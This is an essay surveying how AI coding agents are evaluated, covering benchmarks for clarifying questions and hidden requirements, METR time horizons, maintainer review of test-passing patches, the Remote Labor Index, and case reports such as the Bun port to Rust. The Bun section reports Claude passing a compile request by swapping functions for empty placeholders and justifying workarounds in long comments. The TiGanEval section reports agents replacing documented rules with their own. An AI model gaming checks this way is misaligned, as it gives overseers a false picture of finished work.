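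Each question an agent asks takes up the client's time, and a receptionist with a queue of patients will not answer 40 questions about a reminder app. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, counts the turns an agent needs to clear up an ambiguity and lowers its score if it asks too many questions.

### Paid jobs with a simulated client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to paid work. It started from 100 software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, read the recorded conversations between clients and freelancers and listed what each client had turned out to require. The agent under test receives only an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask a simulated client any number of questions before it starts building, but gets no help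 after that. A job counts as a success only if the software passes every acceptance test.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67 of the 100 jobs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63. Li and colleagues also ran two inexpensive models on the jobs with no questions and with all requirements given at the start. The table shows the results alongside those for Claude Haiku 3.5 on bug reports.

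| Model | Experiment | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | All details given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Vijayvargiya and colleagues | About 15% | 26.8% | About 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Li and colleagues | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Li and colleagues | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In all three rows, asking questions recovered between half and two thirds of the performance lost to missing details. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the newer models don't seem much better at recovering this loss, even though they are far better programmers.

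The main reason was that the agents stopped asking questions too soon. When they stopped, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents mostly understood what they were told. Li and colleagues quizzed them on the requirements that the client had explained in full, and only 3% to 6% of their answers were wrong, though some others were incomplete. The agents had more trouble deciding what to ask about and when to stop than interpreting the client's answers.

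Building the software was about as big a problem as working out what the user wanted. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 jobs when it could ask questions and 25 when it had every requirement, so better questions could have prevented only about half of its failures. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the requirements. With about five requirements per job, it would have completed about 54% of the jobs if its errors were independent. It completed 67%, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer jobs, as expected when choices depend on one another.

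When the models could keep asking questions while they wrote the code, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that answers arriving partway through led the agents to confuse old assumptions with current requirements. Constant contact with the client may therefore not make up for a weak grasp of the request, although stronger models may cope better.

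The simulated client was also better than most real ones, because a second model checked each of its replies against the complete requirements. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, and about 300 of those (7% of all replies) were wrong at first. Real clients also make mistakes, but nobody checks their replies. In the original conversations, about 30% of the requirements that clients added after their first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange, perhaps because the clients had seen something by then. An agent that has to finish its questions before it starts building would miss any requirements that clients think of only after seeing its work.

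There is also some reason to doubt the ranking of the models, because GPT-6 Astra, which came first, helped write the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions. Two people with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency, but Astra may still have had an advantage in interpreting requirements phrased the way it would phrase them. Li and colleagues left out design-heavy jobs, where a client's taste matters most, because no test could score them objectively.

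### Models as interviewers

A requirements interview begins before the stage of clarifying questions, because the interviewer first has to find out what the client's problem is. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a chatbot for these interviews and tested it in 33 simulated ones. It made about as many interviewing errors as human interviewers do, drew out a large portion of the requirements, and adapted its questions to the interviewee's answers. This is the most direct comparison between a model and human analysts, but an interview without textbook mistakes can still miss what the client most needed to mention.

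*From Chat to Interview* (2026) is less positive about such chatbots. It cites earlier research in which models that chatted freely often failed to uncover requirements the client hadn't stated, and asked generic questions at the start. Its remedy is to give the model a structured record of what experienced interviewers do. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) describes an automatic test environment for whole interviews, because earlier evaluations looked at questions a model produced in a single step.

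Most of this research depends on simulated clients, and a study of students suggests that those may be easier to interview than people. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (Binkhonain and Alharbi, 2026), 69 students practised interviewing either staff who played clients or a language model that looked up its answers in stored material. The students found the human clients more realistic and engaging, but those who interviewed the model asked better questions and identified the required features more completely. Consistent answers from a file are good for learning, but an agent that does well with such a client may do worse with a person. Real clients might be harder still, since the staff were also playing a part.

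### Examples that the user can approve

Clients may find it easier to judge an example than to answer an open question. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and others developed, relies on this. A developer types a request, and a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder looks for tests that some candidates pass and others fail, asks the developer whether the expected output is right, and discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

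*Intent Formalization* gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. The user approves a first test, in which the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 give 2, 3, but rejects a second, in which 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. TiCoder infers from the rejection that the result should contain no repeats. The user didn't have to describe this rule or know beforehand that the request was ambiguous.

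If the candidates split evenly on every test, each answer halves the number that remain, so four answers are enough to choose among 16 interpretations. In practice the splits will be less even. The method also relies on at least one candidate having the right interpretation. If every program sends appointment reminders to the number on file, they will all treat a family that shares a phone the same way, and TiCoder won't ask about that case.

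In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct, with and without TiCoder. They were right 40% of the time without it and 84% with it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. An effect this large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people, but the tasks were small benchmark problems and the participants were used to reading tests. A clinic manager would need TiCoder's questions in plain language, such as whether a patient who replies "can't come" at midnight should lose the slot immediately. She could probably answer that, and the examples she approved would stay in the project as tests for later versions.

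### Who can say that a specification is right

Lahiri builds on this in *Intent Formalization*, arguing more broadly that reliable AI-written software depends less on better code generation than on turning what users mean into specifications that a computer can check. These range from a few tests, to conditions the program checks whenever it runs, to logical statements that a prover can establish for every possible input. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a tool can generate correct code from them.

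Code can be checked against a specification, but the specification itself can be checked only against the user's intent, so Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". The practical problem is then to learn as much as possible from the few questions a user will tolerate.

Some mistakes in a specification can be detected without asking anyone. Lahiri and his colleagues use examples of correct inputs and outputs to check two properties. A specification is *sound* if it accepts all the correct outputs, and *complete* if it rejects deliberately altered ones. For the shared-elements task, GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". Given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the correct result, 2, 3, so it passes the first check. But it also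 accepts an empty list, which has no wrong elements and no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Requiring that an element be in the result if and only if it appears in both lists fixes this. Across the evaluation, the automatic checks found five faulty labels or specifications that human reviewers had missed.

These checks still require the user, because someone has to know that 2, 3 was the right answer, but they reduce how much she has to look at. An agent could therefore build the right thing without deeply understanding its user if it asked her to judge a few well-chosen examples.

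Existing software also contains evidence of what people intended, so the claim that only the user can judge a specification seems too strong. Roychoudhury (2025), in *Agentic AI for Software*, agrees that working out the developer's intent is the core difficulty of software engineering, but argues that agents can infer much of it from code. His team's agent, AutoCodeRover, starts from the parts of a program that a problem report mentions, follows their connections to other parts, and works out what each function should do before it changes anything. (He advises SonarSource, whose code-checking tool uses the agent.) This approach needs existing code, which a clinic commissioning its first app doesn't have.

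A user may also approve every example she sees and still regret the result, because neither she nor the agent thought of an important case.

### When the user doesn't know the requirement

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does what the owner asked will charge customers twice. Asking her wouldn't help, because she doesn't know what is in the logs.

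The benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could work out from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The simulated owner's first instruction covers at most two of them, and none in 39% of the tasks. After each failed delivery, the owner learns of one bad consequence, such as an order charged twice, and sends a new instruction. The agent gets up to four attempts. The table shows how often three models met all five requirements.

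| Model | Told to follow the instruction literally, first attempt | Told to treat it as evidence, first attempt | Told to treat it as evidence, by the fourth attempt | All requirements given, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |

The eight strongest models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on the first attempt when they had only the owner's instruction. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts one missed requirement out of five as failure. GPT-5.6 Sol met 49% of the requirements but completed only 11% of the tasks. Feedback on finished work helped a lot, which fits Brooks's advice to show clients a draft. But each round of feedback means something has gone wrong for the owner or her customers.

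Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found that in 72 of them the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements. In 25 it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and in 21 its own trial run printed the violation but it never fixed the problem. In other runs, the agent fixed the one order that the owner had complained about but not the faulty rule behind it. Telling an agent to write a plan first didn't raise the success rate for any of the three models the researchers tried this with.

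Knowing that customers object to paying twice doesn't require a deep understanding of people. The agents mostly failed at investigating the records for signs that the request won't have the effect its author expects. A careful human programmer looks for such signs too, though Liu and colleagues give no human scores for comparison.

The benchmark's designers also made sure that the evidence was somewhere in the project. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 real sessions between people and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that people added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project. The other 48% had to come from elsewhere, such as the person's own knowledge or other people. The clinic's cancellation line would belong to that second group unless somebody had given the agent the phone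 records.

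## Tests on whole programs and paid work

The experiments with vague requests used hidden tests or a simulated client to decide whether a program was right. Other evaluations use longer jobs and human judges, such as the maintainers of a software project or people who decide whether a paying client would accept the work.

### How long a job an agent can finish

The best-known measure of long software jobs is METR's *50% time horizon*, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do each of its tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent's curve gives it a 70% chance on one-hour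 tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 30% on four-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but that doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

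The horizon has grown very quickly. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

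Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, METR's 2026 update implies roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons also depend heavily on the required success rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April 2026, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours.

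METR warns against treating the horizon as a measure of ordinary work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the results. A "two-hour task" is one that a newcomer with no background knowledge could do in two hours, which may be very different from two hours of work by somebody who knows the project. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

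This puts nearly the whole collection at level 1, a specification with an oracle. Losing track during long tasks is a real obstacle to building software, and a longer horizon shows that agents can carry out more work without doing so. But it is very little evidence about whether they could find out what a clinic needs.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved when the code passes a set of tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer also has to read the proposed change, called a *pull request*, and decide whether to merge it. METR has twice compared the two standards.

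METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues (reported bugs or requested features) from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each. The agent couldn't see the tests the maintainers had written, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge.

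Four of those 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with documentation, three with formatting or data types, and two with other aspects of code quality. One got the core function wrong despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do such work from scratch.

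One issue was a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a text while treating an emoji as a single character, even when the computer stores it as several. The issue gave the function's name and arguments and linked to a related function in the project. The agent's version checks the types of all three arguments and uses its own routine to find where each character ends. The maintainer's version has no type checks and calls other functions to count the characters and find the breaks. The issue didn't specify either approach, but somebody who knew the project's conventions would probably have written it the maintainer's way.

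The first study was small, and in it METR's staff judged other people's projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. METR paid four active maintainers of three of these projects to review the code as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests.

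That figure already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw 34% became 50%. With only 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would turn the same 34% into between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

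The gap between tests and reviewers is too large to come from that alone. Before the adjustment, the automatic grader scored the models 35 points higher on average than the maintainers did; after it, the gap was 24 points. The result was much the same when METR also counted patches that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR found weaker evidence that acceptance by maintainers was also rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, but this depended on which models it included.

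The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could have fixed many of the problems. Models have also improved since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the share may well be different now.

### What the reviewers objected to

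The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem, it broke something else, or the code was poor. The Decoder points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors that the tests had missed, not style.

A patch that breaks something else contains a coding error, since everyone involved wanted the rest of the program to keep working. A patch that doesn't fix the problem usually contains one too, because the issue describes the problem. But an agent could also misread the issue and write good code for the wrong problem. METR's categories don't separate coding errors from misreadings, so the study doesn't show how often agents misunderstood the person who reported the issue.

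Objections to quality are harder to classify. A long-winded function without documentation may work perfectly, but maintainers object because they will have to look after it for years. The issue didn't mention these concerns, so in a sense the agent failed to work out what the maintainers wanted. But it didn't need much insight into people to do so, because the project's existing code and documentation show its conventions. An agent that misses them could be told, as METR suggests, "you forgot to add documentation". Better code quality also accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from the same year.

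Some of what people wanted appears only in the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that issues and pull requests often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. Tests written to check one particular change can also be too strict, and may fail an agent that solves the problem in a different way. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 issues had a patch that the tests rejected but the maintainers would have accepted, but OpenAI mentions finding such mismatches in SWE-bench Verified too.

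Each issue in both METR studies came from a project that had already accepted a human solution to it, so none of the reviewers had to decide whether a change was worth making.

### Freelance jobs

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from 2025, was an early test based on freelance work, where each job has a client and a price. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total, and reports that the best models of the time couldn't solve most of them.

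In some SWE-Lancer tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses between proposals for doing a job. This is a little closer to deciding what to build than writing code is. But a client had already described the problem, and other people had already come up with the solutions, so the model only had to recognise a good one. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* presents a set of more than 1,100 freelance-style tasks that a program can score without human graders. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it also removes the client's judgement again.

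*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also uses human judges and covers much more than software. Its 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, include architectural plans, animated videos, 3D models, music, games and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An agent receives the brief and the client's files and produces the work. Three trained people then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that a majority of the judges accept. The judges agreed with each other about 94% of the time.

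The table shows how the scores have risen since the index began. The November figures come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the 10 November ranking. The July figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI.

| Date | Model | Projects completed to a professional's standard |
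|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

The Center for AI Safety says the top score doubles every three months. That rate can't last long, since one more doubling would take the score above 80% and the next would take it past 100%.

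Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more resources. In 2025 they could spend at most $30 per project, and some had a default limit of one hour. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run) and more than 30 professional programs. Brooks advised showing drafts to people, but here a second agent inspected each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

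METR's method doesn't work on these projects because, as the Center for AI Safety found, a model's success rate doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that take a person hours. An agent's time horizon therefore doesn't show that it can do every freelance job of that length.

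### Why the work fell short of the brief

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the judges' written reasons in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. A piece of work could have more than one fault:

- 45.6% was of poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes
- 35.7% was incomplete, such as a video of 8 seconds where the brief asked for 8 minutes
- 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files
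- 14.8% was inconsistent, such as a house that looked different in each picture

These are almost entirely faults of execution, such as delivering eight seconds of video, rather than misjudgments of a client's unstated wishes. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when checking it means looking at it or playing with it, as in architecture, games and websites.

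The newer models make subtler mistakes. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the small prongs that hold the stone looked crude. Another project called for a plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety, which also showed an animated advertisement, judged that no client would accept any of Fable 5's three pieces as finished work.

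Welingelichte Kringen reports that the best models now do well on sound, images, reports and looking up data. They still have the most trouble with projects whose many files have to fit together, and they also often fail at programming jobs.

The index is weak evidence that agents understand clients and lack only skill, because it removes most of the opportunities to misunderstand. Each brief came from the freelancer who had finished the job. The researchers checked that it contained enough information and asked the freelancer for anything missing. They also left out work that requires talking to the client. The agents were told not to ask questions, and with briefs this complete they had less reason to.

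In some projects, the professional's version had extra features that the brief didn't mention. The researchers told the judges to ignore these and to expect the AI's version to leave them out. This is fair to the agents, but it gives a freelancer no credit for noticing something useful that the client hadn't asked for.

The judges weren't the clients either. They spent about 11 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to spot a crude drawing but perhaps not to find out that a website confuses its users. Automatic judging has been less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from a language model that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it to match the scores people gave earlier models. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

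To catch the faked bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, but the models are weak at operating 3D programs. If the builder and the critic share a weakness, they can agree that work is finished when a client would see at once that it isn't. This matters for any agent meant to build software without a person checking it.

### Whole applications and the problems people chose

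To judge a whole application, somebody has to use it. The Remote Labor Index includes a few whole applications, and the judges tried them out. In 2025 the agents made web games that worked but had unprofessional graphics, and they did well on interactive charts, where most of the work is writing code. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 types of work, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Mazeika and colleagues left out desktop applications and back-end development, which is work on the part of a program that runs on a server, because the judges couldn't evaluate them in a web browser. A score of 41% on the index therefore doesn't mean that an agent could do 41% of software jobs.

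They also left out work that takes time to evaluate. Their example is search engine optimisation, where a client has to wait to see whether more people find the website. The same rule would exclude the clinic's app and much other useful software, so a test that must be scored immediately can only measure how finished a program looks and whether it does what the brief says.

Brand and Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reach a similar conclusion in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), which reviews the Remote Labor Index and two other collections of professional tasks. They expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that an AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish.

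The way researchers collect these tasks also limits which problems the tasks can cover. Somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it as an issue, and has to decide it is worth paying to solve before posting a freelance job. If the clinic manager had known that patients couldn't get through to cancel, she might have posted a job for a cancellation line, and an agent might have done it well. Because she didn't know, there was no job for researchers to include in a benchmark.

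## Case reports of software built with little human direction

Case reports describe projects that somebody actually carried out, sometimes with real users, so they aren't limited to problems that fit into a benchmark. But people mostly write up projects that worked. If 100 teams leave agents to build an ambitious program and five succeed, readers will probably hear from those five. A case can therefore show that something is possible, but not how often it works. Most of the cases here also come from companies that sell AI, which have a reason to play down how much people helped.

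### Translating Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

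Sumner chose the problem and worked out that switching to Rust could solve it. Users wanted a toolkit that didn't crash, but Bun kept leaking memory and sometimes crashing, largely because Zig programmers have to specify by hand where the program releases each piece of memory. Forgetting to release memory causes a leak, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects much of the code that would misuse it.

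The oracle was Bun's own test suite, which makes over a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig one.

Sumner gave Claude substantial direction in rewriting Bun in Rust. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, had it write the results up as a guide, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each task, one copy wrote the code, and two others, which hadn't seen the writer's reasoning, looked for ways it could be wrong. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching and changed the instructions whenever he saw something go wrong.

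At one point Sumner asked for every part of the project to compile, and Claude removed the errors by replacing the offending functions with empty placeholders. The request didn't rule this out, though no programmer would have meant it. Claude had also begun writing long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within a few hours. Misread requests occur even at level 1, but a single added rule fixed this one.

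The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, so Claude cost roughly $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced, not counting his own time. The new version fixes 128 bugs. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. The port also broke 19 things that had worked before, which the team has since fixed. One of them broke because Claude had left a placeholder number in the code, which the million checks hadn't caught. It cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that.

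Anthropic has shipped the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. This confirms that the port is in use, but the only evidence for its cost and the amount of supervision is Sumner's own account.

As usual at level 1, people had already done the work of understanding users, in this case through five years of decisions about what JavaScript developers want. Human programmers also rely on what others have already understood. Sumner began Bun in 2021 by translating part of another tool, esbuild, line by line.

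### A compiler and a scheduling rule

When a program has no old version, somebody has to assemble the checks for the new one. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) that this took most of his effort when he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. He chose the task to find the model's limits, and earlier models had done much worse on it. Nobody needed the result, since better C compilers are already available for free.

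Each copy ran in an endless loop. It picked whichever problem looked most obvious, left a note so the others would avoid it, worked on the problem and started again with an empty memory. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the copies had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor.

The agents got stuck when they first tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is one giant task, so all 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having GCC, the standard free compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler do a random selection of the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and trying again with fewer of them narrowed it down. Each copy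 could then look for a different bug. This method depends on having a finished compiler to compare with, which fits Marron's point that such feats start from an existing program or a formal specification.

Carlini warns that the checks must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Most projects have nothing like GCC to compare with. Marron observes that they rely on people to write thorough tests and review the code carefully, which he calls monotonous, difficult and error-prone work.

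The compiler also has serious limits. Its output runs more slowly than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and on ordinary PC processors the compiler relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several limitations without full success. Chris Lattner, who created the rival compiler Clang, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the writing. A developer of the database RavenDB is harsher in *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, guessing that turning the compiler into a production tool would take about as much work as writing one from scratch.

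The same post also criticises a copy of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, that the internet company Cloudflare built with AI in about a week. Cloudflare called the result highly experimental, but several customers were already using it in production. Within days, people found critical security holes, some of them exact copies of holes that the makers of Next.js had already found and fixed. A rebuilt program reflects what its original developers understood about users only where that understanding shows in what the agents copy or test, and in this case some of what the makers of Next.js had learned about attackers was lost.

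Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor time and some memory, so if a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors go to waste. Google's engineers chose the problem and supplied a simulator that replays past workloads. AlphaEvolve wrote many versions of the rule, the simulator scored them, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve could find a new rule instead of copying an old program because the need was already expressed as a number. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, though people outside Google can't easily check that figure.

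The rule helps Google's users a little, and AlphaEvolve didn't need to know anything about them to find it. A clinic can also count its missed appointments, so the same method could in principle reduce them. But the clinic would need a simulator that predicts how patients will react to something nobody has tried, and simulations of people aren't reliable enough for that yet.

### From a loose request to a program in use

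For programs built from a loose request, the informative cases are the ones that people kept using and correcting.

The largest case here comes from OpenAI, where a team spent five months building an internal product. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code, including the tests. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that people at OpenAI use the product every day, that some outside testers also have it, and that it breaks and gets fixed. He estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

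He sums up the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." The steering seems to have been considerable, since five months of guidance adds up to far more direction than a loose request, even if each instruction was short. A comment on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, puts the product at over a million lines and focuses on the harness, meaning the guides and automatic checks that surround the agents. It argues that a harness is an attempt to write down what experienced developers know, which can only go so far, so it should direct people's attention to where their input matters most.

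*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, by Wang, Aramburu Núñez and colleagues, describes a smaller case, a hospital app that tracks the stock of radioactive seeds placed inside the body to treat cancer. The app was built by "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want in ordinary language and a model writes the code. Physicists oversaw the whole process. Colleagues with minimal coding experience could then change the app themselves, which matters because a lot of in-house physics software has too few people to maintain it. Wang planned the study, analysed the data and wrote the first draft of the paper, so the paper offers no outside assessment of the app, and the experience comes from one institution.

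The people instructing the model already knew what the app was for, like the nurse who builds her own shift planner. Other clinicians have done the same. *The VIBE-HI framework* lists a platform for analysing protein data, published in June 2025, that a researcher built with four prompts in under ten minutes, for less than two dollars, without writing any code himself. Nine months later, ophthalmologists published a calculation aid for laser eye surgery, based on data from 1,268 eyes, that they had developed entirely by conversation with a model. These reports may overrepresent successes, because a doctor whose prompts produced something useless would have had little to publish.

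*The VIBE-HI framework* also quotes Willison's rule that nobody should put code into production that they couldn't explain to someone else. The rule makes sense for a surgical aid, since a wrong formula can look as plausible on the screen as a right one. It also limits what experts can deploy on their own, because many of them can't explain the code even when they know exactly what it should do.

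### Turning complaints into changes

Some companies now have agents act on users' complaints about their software. IgniteTech (2026), a business software company, made the boldest claim in a November press release. The company says its system takes a customer's bug report and interviews the customer until it understands the problem. It then reproduces the bug, writes and tests a fix, and puts it into the live product. Finally, it repeats the customer's original steps to check that the fix works, and tells the customer. Feature requests go through the same process.

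Each job is still at level 2, since a person has asked for something. The arrangement comes closer to level 3 because no employee picks the jobs. People write a "blueprint" in advance that states what each product is for. The system compares every request with it, and requests that don't fit go to a person. People also keep control of logins, payments, deleting data and anything sent outside the company.

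IgniteTech's main evidence is a story about its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, who wrote two internal tools himself in under two months. While he spent four days on a jury in September with his phone off, one of the tools, an account management system called Anvil, released four new versions containing 17 changes that five colleagues had asked for. This would be an example of software changing on request without a programmer, but the users worked for the same company and could easily complain if a change was wrong. The company admits that the system makes mistakes and doesn't always build a feature the way the requester intended, but it gives no failure rate, and 17 changes mean little without one. What the company describes for customers is mostly plans.

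In a second press release from December, GFI Software (2026) says its version of the system delivered 27 fixes to customers between 5 October and 12 November, or about five a week. The release isn't independent, because Vaughan also runs GFI. Six of the fixes were for problems that had been open for between seven and 22 months. On the tickets GFI timed, the system typically began changing code 36 minutes after receiving the ticket. The release quotes two customers who confirm that their fixes worked.

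With customers, however, a technical lead at GFI approved every fix before it went out. The system worked on as many as 48 tickets in a day but delivered 27 fixes in 39 days, and GFI doesn't explain what happened to the other tickets. Some may have needed no fix, and others may still be open. The automatic checks also caught a flaw in the system's own work 18 times in about three weeks, which suggests that the checks are both effective and necessary.

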